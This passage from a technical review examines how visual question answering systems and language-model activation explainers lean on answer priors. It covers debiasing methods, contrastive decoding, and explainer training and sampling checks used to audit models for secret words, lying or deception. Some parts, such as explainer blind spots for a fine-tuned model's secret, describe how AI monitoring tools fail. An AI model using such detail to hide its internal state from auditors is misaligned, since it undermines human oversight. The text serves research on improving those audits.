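| RUBi (Cadene and colleagues) | 38.5 → 47.1 | 42.9 → 68.7 | 12.8 → 20.3 | 43.2 → 43.2 |
| CSS (Chen, Yan and colleagues) | 39.7 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 44.0 | 12.7 → 12.8 | 45.9 → 47.5 |
| Random images (Zhu and colleagues) | 41.5 → 57.6 | 43.5 → 86.5 | 13.6 → 29.9 | 48.2 → 50.0 |

These scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes-or-no questions, 15% ask for a number and 56% have other answers. Of the 16 points that training with random images gained, about 12.5 therefore came from yes-or-no questions and only about 1 from questions with other answers, where RUBi gained nothing. The system that Teney and colleagues built to ignore the image scored 83.3% on the yes-or-no questions, so even 86.5% is not strong evidence of better image use. CSS gained little overall, but more than half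 of its gain came from questions with other answers, which are much harder to guess.

Zhu and colleagues also report a slight improvement on VQA v2, where the prior is still useful, from 63.5% to 63.7%. However, the 63.5% is Ramakrishnan and colleagues' result for their own copy of UpDn. Zhu and colleagues' copy was already 1.8 points better on VQA-CP v2 before debiasing, so debiasing may have lowered its accuracy on VQA v2.

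Adversarial training had the clearest side effects. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, applied it to a later implementation of UpDn and held out a tenth of the training questions. On VQA-CP v1, which comes from the original and more uneven VQA dataset, test accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.7%, but accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 65.8% to 46.9%. On VQA-CP v2, the adversary made training so unstable that no setting beat the ordinary network until Grand and Belinkov introduced the adversary gradually. Test accuracy then rose by 3.5 points, but accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 10.9 points.

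The change in accuracy on VQA-CP v1 varied greatly with the wording of the question. About 90% of training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "no", while most of those in the test set have the answer "yes". Accuracy on these questions rose from 17% to 93%, roughly what a network would score by answering "yes" every time. Grand and Belinkov take the high accuracy on yes-or-no questions as a sign that the network had partly learned to answer without the prior, but it would also score highly if it had reversed the prior. On questions with other answers, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 27.0%. The network had lost some of the information about what the question was asking for. For example, when asked what animal was in a picture, it answered "beach".

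Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that UpDn lost less than one point on VQA v2. Grand and Belinkov later found a loss of 11 points. They could not fully explain the difference but suspect that implementation details caused it.

HINT and SCR, both from 2019, use human annotations to train a network so that its answer responds most strongly to the image regions that people consider relevant. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) trained UpDn with both methods, then repeated the training with the wrong regions. Without either method, UpDn scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2.

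| Regions that the training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, the same throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences within a column is statistically significant. All the versions lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues therefore suspected that the methods worked by making the network forget the usual answers. To test this, they dropped the regions altogether and added a term to the loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the right one:

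L = BCE(P, A) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, P is the list of the network's scores for all answers, A is the list of correct scores, and 0 is a list of zeros. Applying this to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy, about the same as HINT and SCR. On VQA v2, where forgetting the usual answers hurts, it lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 62.6%, while HINT and SCR lowered it to 61.3%.

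The annotations had some effect on which regions the networks used. For each correct answer, Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the most influential region was among the three most relevant. It was for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. These rates were higher than after training on irrelevant or random regions, but the difference did not improve accuracy. RUBi barely changed the match with human attention. On a scale where people score 0.62 and chance is 0, the score went from 0.431 to 0.443 for Cadene and colleagues' own network and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn.

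Reich and Schultz (2024) defend such methods in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, arguing that researchers had tested them on faulty data. A VQA network receives a description of the image from an object detector, and this description often lacks the object that the question is about. Directing the network to the object's region then teaches it nothing useful. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective once this is corrected. The results of Shrestha and colleagues are therefore strong evidence about the source of the published gains, but weaker evidence against training a network to use the right region.

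Other researchers tried to measure reliance on the prior directly, so as not to infer it from VQA-CP. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, score each answer to each type of question as

(1 − precision) × σ(share of that answer in training)

and average the results. Precision is how often the system is right when it gives that answer, so the score should be high for a system that wrongly gives common answers. But the sigmoid of a share between 0 and 1 always lies between 0.50 and 0.73. A given error rate on an answer that makes up 90% of the training data counts only 1.4 times as much as the same error rate on one that makes up 1%. The score therefore mostly measures how often the system is wrong.

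Published gains from a single training method reach 16 points, but only about 1 or 2 points, on questions with many possible answers, plausibly reflect better use of the image. Most of the rest came from evening out or reversing the systems' preference for the usual answers.

### Contrastive decoding re-examined

Contrastive decoding is still in use, and two studies from 2026 tested whether it works for the reason its designers gave. In July, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined VCD, ICD and SID in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They put 9,000 questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B about whether an object was in a picture, half of them about absent objects. A useful correction should push wrong "yes" answers towards "no" and leave correct ones unchanged.

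VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". The correction's AUC for picking out the wrong "yes" answers is 0.52 for VCD, 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID. Bendre and colleagues suggest that the subtraction achieves little because the run on the altered input still contains much of the information about whether the object is there, and subtracting it largely cancels that information out.

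They also replaced the correction with a single constant, added on every question to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, beating all three methods and the unmodified model's 85.5%. They chose it using the same questions they tested it on, which favours it slightly. A constant contains no information about any image, so it can only have helped by moving the threshold between "yes" and "no".

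For written captions, the measure was the percentage that mentioned an object not in the picture. "Sampling" draws each token at random according to its probability, and "greedy" always takes the most likely token.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, with the plausibility filter | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, with the plausibility filter | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
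| Sampling with the plausibility filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models, and for two of them the filter did better without contrast than with it. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction in LLaVA-1.5-7B with random noise of similar size, the figure fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for VCD and hardly changed for SID. Part of the reported benefit of contrastive decoding therefore comes from comparing it with plain sampling, which more often picks unlikely words.

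They conclude that the corrections are unrelated to hallucination, partly because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the corrections. That conclusion is too strong for SID, whose AUC of 0.69 is clearly above chance. Only about 7% of the "yes" answers were wrong, and with so few wrong answers, hallucination can explain little of the variation even if the ranking is fairly good. But on average SID still pushed wrong answers towards "yes", though less strongly than right ones.

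The second study reached a more favourable verdict on some methods. In November, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, gave models 2,000 pictures, each with five objects to choose from. They measured whether the correction favours a real object g over an absent one h:

(z_g − z⁻_g) − (z_h − z⁻_h)

A positive value means the correction widens the real object's lead or narrows its deficit. This measure avoids the effect of a general tendency to say "yes", and it uses the logits from before any filtering. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer. AvisC is another method that alters how the model represents the image.

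| Method | Correction favours the real object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The two studies agree that VCD doesn't work as intended. A stronger contrast helped the methods whose corrections nearly always favoured the real object, but it hurt the others. Whether a correction favours the real object also depends on the model. With InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, ICD's correction did so on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

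On yes-or-no questions like those in the July study, SID had the highest overall accuracy, but it answered "yes" more often whether or not the object was there. AvisC raised the share of present objects it detected from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false detections from 8.1% to 7.0%, a pattern that Chen, Li and colleagues regard as genuine improvement.

AvisC is the best candidate for a contrast that makes better use of the image, but its 12-point gain could also come from less random sampling. If the altered run gave all five options the same logit, the formula would multiply the differences between the original logits by 1 + α. This is the same as lowering the sampling temperature, which brings the output closer to greedy decoding. The accuracies in the table are for sampled answers, so they could rise even if the contrast added no information about the image. Comparing AvisC with greedy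 decoding of the unmodified model on the same questions would show how much of the gain remains.

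## Training and running explainers so that they use the activations

Most attempts to make explainers use their activations have changed the training questions, the reward or how researchers query a finished tool. Methods from visual question answering (VQA), such as adversarial training, have had little influence on this work so far.

### Training questions that the text does not answer

An explainer can answer well without using the activations when the question nearly determines the answer, and can rely on text inversion when the target's text nearly determines it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues argue that the LatentQA questions in the original recipe reward little beyond text inversion. They also suspect that many answers are hard to retrieve from the activations.

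They replaced these questions with new ones about the target's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations over that text. For example, the question might be which method the target is about to try next.

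They made three other changes:

- **On-policy text.** The original context-prediction examples use web pages. To predict the next words of a web page, an explainer mainly needs the preceding text. Bauer and colleagues used reasoning written by the target itself (on-policy text), because its next words depend more on what the target is computing.
- **More layers.** The original explainer receives activations from one layer, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the target. The new one receives five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25 of 36.
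- **Stronger injection.** They doubled the length of the vector that the program adds at each placeholder.

The table shows scores on AObench, adjusted for chance. Every run used 50 million training tokens.

| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with on-policy text | 0.274 |
| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

The new questions made more difference than any other single change. The full paper reports a gain of about 0.05 from using five layers, but the workshop abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that extra layers lowered the training loss without substantially improving test results. Stronger injection hardly changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

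A higher AObench score doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from information that isn't in the text. Some of the 11 tests, such as identifying the subject of a problem, can be passed by text inversion. Bauer and colleagues describe the new explainer as marginally more capable but substantially easier to use, since it gives more specific answers and follows instructions better.

The quality of the new questions also depends on how well Sonnet judges what the text reveals. To check this, researchers could give each question to a text reader and drop those it answers correctly. They could also have the target continue from the same point several times and drop questions whose answers differ between continuations. If the target has not yet settled on its next method, no explainer can read that method from the activations, and the question rewards guessing.

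*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* takes its answers from the target's behaviour in this way, using five sampled responses to each prompt. It trains an observer, which is the target itself with an added role for answering questions. The observer reads the conversation directly, so it has access to the target's computation at every layer and token.

Some of its training questions are multiple-choice and about the target's next response. The wrong options come from four other models' responses to the same prompt. Every option is something a language model would plausibly write, so knowing how models generally respond is less useful than knowing this target. The same design could work for explainers.

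The observer reached an average AUC of 0.907 on tests for sycophancy, lying and similar behaviour, compared with 0.796 for an Activation Oracle and 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript. Two larger models with the same training as the observer scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers attribute the observer's lead over these models to its access to the target's internals. However, both larger models also scored below the outside model, which had no special training, so the training may instead have suited them badly.

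### Rewarding answers that change with the activation

Researchers can also train an explainer by having it write several answers, scoring them and making the better ones more likely. Bauer and colleagues used a language model to score whether each answer was specific enough to be proved wrong, added any insight, avoided obvious errors, followed the instructions and changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context.

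Some test scores improved and others got worse, and Bauer and colleagues are not confident that the result is more useful to researchers. They also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but the explainer often collapsed into a narrow range of outputs. They blame the judge in particular, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones even when given explicit criteria.

Like AObench's similar test, the swap criterion doesn't require the new answer to be correct. A safer reward would use complementary pairs with known answers, such as two Taboo targets, and give credit only when both answers are right. This reward would not need a judge.

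Dingeto had a similar problem with natural language autoencoders. Two training methods rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but individual claims did no better on an independent check. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

Training the target worked better. Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to the target during training and rewards it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On small artificial models, newly trained verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, they were right 44 to 46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it. Researchers have to choose the facts in advance and retrain the target, so the method can't help them find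 a secret they haven't thought of.

Longer training does not always help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, every test score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at revealing when a text was written and how the target had solved a mathematics problem. The researchers suggest that details that help reconstruction may have displaced details useful to an auditor.

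Which model supplies the training activations also matters. Bauer and colleagues propose training on activations from fine-tuned models to make explainers better at detecting what fine-tuning changed. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that training on a single fine-tuned model can create a blind spot for that model's secret. Mixing many models with different secrets might avoid this, because the explainer would then need each secret's trace to tell the models apart.

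### Turning the activation into text before asking the question

An explainer that receives the question and the activation together can let the question shape what it reports. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate the two steps in a method called AVPO:

1. An inverter receives the activation of a text's last token and tries to reconstruct the text, which is at most 64 tokens long. It never receives the question.
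2. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, answers the question from the reconstructed text alone.

The inverter first learns from examples of activations paired with their source texts. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text. A reward ranks these by how well Qwen3-32B can use them to answer questions about the text's main point and details, and by how many names and numbers they preserve. Further training makes the inverter more likely to write reconstructions like the higher-ranked ones.

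With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this preference training raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.624, while the best competing explainer scored 0.492. With Mistral-Small-24B, the final score was 0.638, against 0.516 for the best competitor. Qwen3-32B supplied the training rewards and graded the test, which may favour AVPO. Qwen3-32B's skill at answering questions can't explain the whole gain, because it also answered the questions before preference training.

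The question prior can't affect the reconstruction, and users can read the reconstruction to see what an answer is based on. However, the inverter is still a language model and may add likely details that the activation doesn't contain. If the activation shows only that the text is about an awards ceremony, the inverter may add a likely host and date. The answering model also has a question prior, which it uses when the reconstruction leaves something out.

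A test on one-sentence summaries of medical cases shows both effects. Each summary gave a patient's name, age and sex. The last row is the blind baseline, in which the answering model received no text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
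| No text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names than LatentQA but rarely recovered the right one. After preference training, it identified the patient's sex no more often than a model given no information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training rewards rarely depended on such details.

AVPO is text inversion by design. Its training target is the source text, so training doesn't reward it for reporting a secret word or an intention that the text doesn't contain. It suits questions about what an activation retains from the text, but an auditor who already has the text would learn little from it.

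### Rewarding descriptions that rule out alternatives

Lek and colleagues changed the reward for natural language autoencoders. The standard reward compares the original activation with a single reconstructed vector. The best reconstruction depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description, so a description can rule out many possibilities without increasing the reward.

They illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right, each of length 1. The average of the four is zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the expected squared error is still 2 and the reward doesn't distinguish this description from an empty one.

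Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it, given the noisy activation and the description. Suppose the true activation points right, but the noisy version points between right and up. The description "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The reward sums how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels.

The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own training runs under the standard reward. All figures are percentages.

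| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard | Flow-NLA | True continuation chosen: standard | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 96.0 | 95.4 |

Flow-NLA reduced false detail in the descriptions, which remained about as useful for identifying a text's continuation. Their usefulness for predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification rose slightly with Gemma and fell slightly with the other two models. Most claims in the descriptions still had no support in the text. Like the standard reward, the new one favours anything that helps recover the activation, so it can still reward false statements.

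### Choices when running an explainer

Auditors who use an existing explainer can't change its training, but they can choose which activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions they supplied. But more positions also make text inversion easier. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested an autoencoder that received 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for one that received a single position.

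The best choice also depends on where the information is. In the same study, Taboo models carried their secret word most clearly at the start of the reply, so averaging activations over a longer stretch made the word harder to find. When a model had made up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage. The layer can matter even more. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, an explainer for Qwen3.6-27B named 6% of secret words when it read a layer halfway through the target model, and 41% when it read a layer three quarters of the way through.

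If auditors can list the possible answers, they can compare the probabilities that the explainer gives to each one. The same study did this for the 20 words in its Taboo test, and accuracy rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% for Gemma-2-9B. When the explainer wrote freely, generic words such as "secret" had often taken probability away from the right answer. However, the method always picks an answer from the list, even if the true answer isn't on it.

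For open questions, auditors can sample several answers and keep only those on which most samples agree. On a Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues' explainer was right 46.6% of the time. When they required at least 8 of 10 samples to agree, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those were right, but the filter discarded about three fifths of the right answers. Agreement between samples is much more informative than the explainer's stated confidence. In the study of calibration, the explainer for Gemma-2-9B almost always reported 100% confidence, although it was usually wrong.

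How often sampled answers agree depends on how random the sampling is. In the calibration study, with one method that strongly favours likely answers, all ten samples gave the same answer, whether or not it was right. At ordinary settings, five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable temperature for the remaining words.

Samples can also agree because they share a question prior. If an explainer ignores the activation and answers "No" to a question 95% of the time, at least 8 of 10 samples will say "No" in about 99% of cases, so nearly every answer passes the filter. A shared prior doesn't explain Bauer and colleagues' result, because an explainer that named the same word for every target would be right for only one of the words. But it could easily be the only reason samples agree on an auditor's yes-or-no question.

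The remedy is to draw the same number of samples with activations from unrelated texts. If "No" appears in 9 of 10 samples with the target's activations and in 9 of 10 with the unrelated ones, the agreement is not evidence about this target. If "No" appears in only 2 of 10 samples with the unrelated activations, the target's activations probably contributed to the answer. A text baseline is still needed to rule out text inversion.

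Rewording the question is another quick check. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, samples for one wording might well have agreed on "10", but a second wording mostly produced "12". An answer that stays the same across several wordings is less likely to come from one particular phrase. But an explainer can have the same prior under every wording, so rewording doesn't replace the blind run.

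### Which methods from image question answering could transfer

Balanced training data is the easiest method to transfer. Researchers could train an explainer on complementary pairs, so that no question has a usual answer. If each pair came from differently fine-tuned target models given the same text, text inversion would also be useless.

A second option is to train on mismatched activations, as some VQA methods did with random images. Training the explainer to answer "I cannot tell" in these cases would avoid the VQA methods' side effect of favouring rare answers. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this on explainers.

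The mismatched pairs would need to be chosen carefully. "Is the model lying?" has a right answer for almost any conversation, so pairing it with a random activation doesn't make it unanswerable. If every mismatch paired a question about a secret word with an activation from a recipe, the explainer could learn to refuse only when the topics differ and keep guessing when they match. Better examples would ask about invented people, using activations from a model that has never learned about them. "I cannot tell" would have been the right reply in the experiment where an explainer attributed facts to an ordinary Llama. The test set should also contain answerable questions, to check that the explainer doesn't refuse too often.

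A third option is to subtract the explainer's scores without activations from its scores with them, as contrastive decoding does for images. This also seems untested on explainers, although researchers have tried related subtractions. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) subtracts a base model's log-probabilities from those of its fine-tuned version to bring out what fine-tuning added. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted activations before an autoencoder described them.

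For a fixed yes-or-no question, the score without activations is the same for every item, so subtracting it only moves the threshold. That shift could still help an explainer that always answers "No". *RBCorr* (2026) describes a similar correction for ordinary language models, which subtracts each option's average log-probability over a small set in which each option is correct equally often. In the earlier sycophancy example, where the margins range from −1 to −4, subtracting their average of −2.5 would make all four answers correct.

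Subtraction is riskier for free text, where it changes the probability of every word. *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports that subtraction reduces hallucinations in vision-language models but makes their writing worse. It can also favour the wrong answer, as Chen and colleagues found with VCD. A first trial on explainers would be easier to interpret with a fixed list of answers. It should also compare several kinds of blind input.

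Ensemble training would use a blind explainer to give less weight to examples that can be answered from the question alone. Using a text reader instead would extend the idea to text inversion, because the explainer would learn mainly from questions that can't be answered from the text. Some of those questions won't be answerable from the activations either, and researchers would have to remove them first. Adversarial training looks less suitable. In VQA, it damaged the system's understanding of questions even though it acted on a separate question vector. An explainer has no such vector, because the same layers process the question and the activation. None of the explainer recipes described above uses either method.

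### When the prior is right

Removing the prior can make answers worse. Suppose 10% of conversations involve deception, and an activation is three times as likely to come from a deceptive conversation as from an honest one. The odds of deception are then

(0.1 × 3) : (0.9 × 1) = 1 : 3

so the probability is 25%, and "no" is the better answer. An explainer whose prior has been completely removed would compare only the 3 with the 1 and answer "yes". It would be wrong three times out of four.

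The corrected score can still help an auditor choose which conversations to read, since it shows where the activation shifts the explainer away from the usual answer. A verdict on a single conversation should include the prior if it fits the conversations under audit. It may not fit, because an explainer's prior comes from its training data, where the answers may have very different frequencies.

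In that case, the auditor can replace the prior instead of removing it. If the explainer was trained on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and its probabilities are well calibrated, the auditor can add log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2 to the log-odds of "yes". The answer then becomes "yes" only if the evidence from the activation favours deception by more than nine to one.

The prior helps with factual questions if the auditor wants the right answer about the world, as in the LeBron James example, but it can hide what the target itself has learned.
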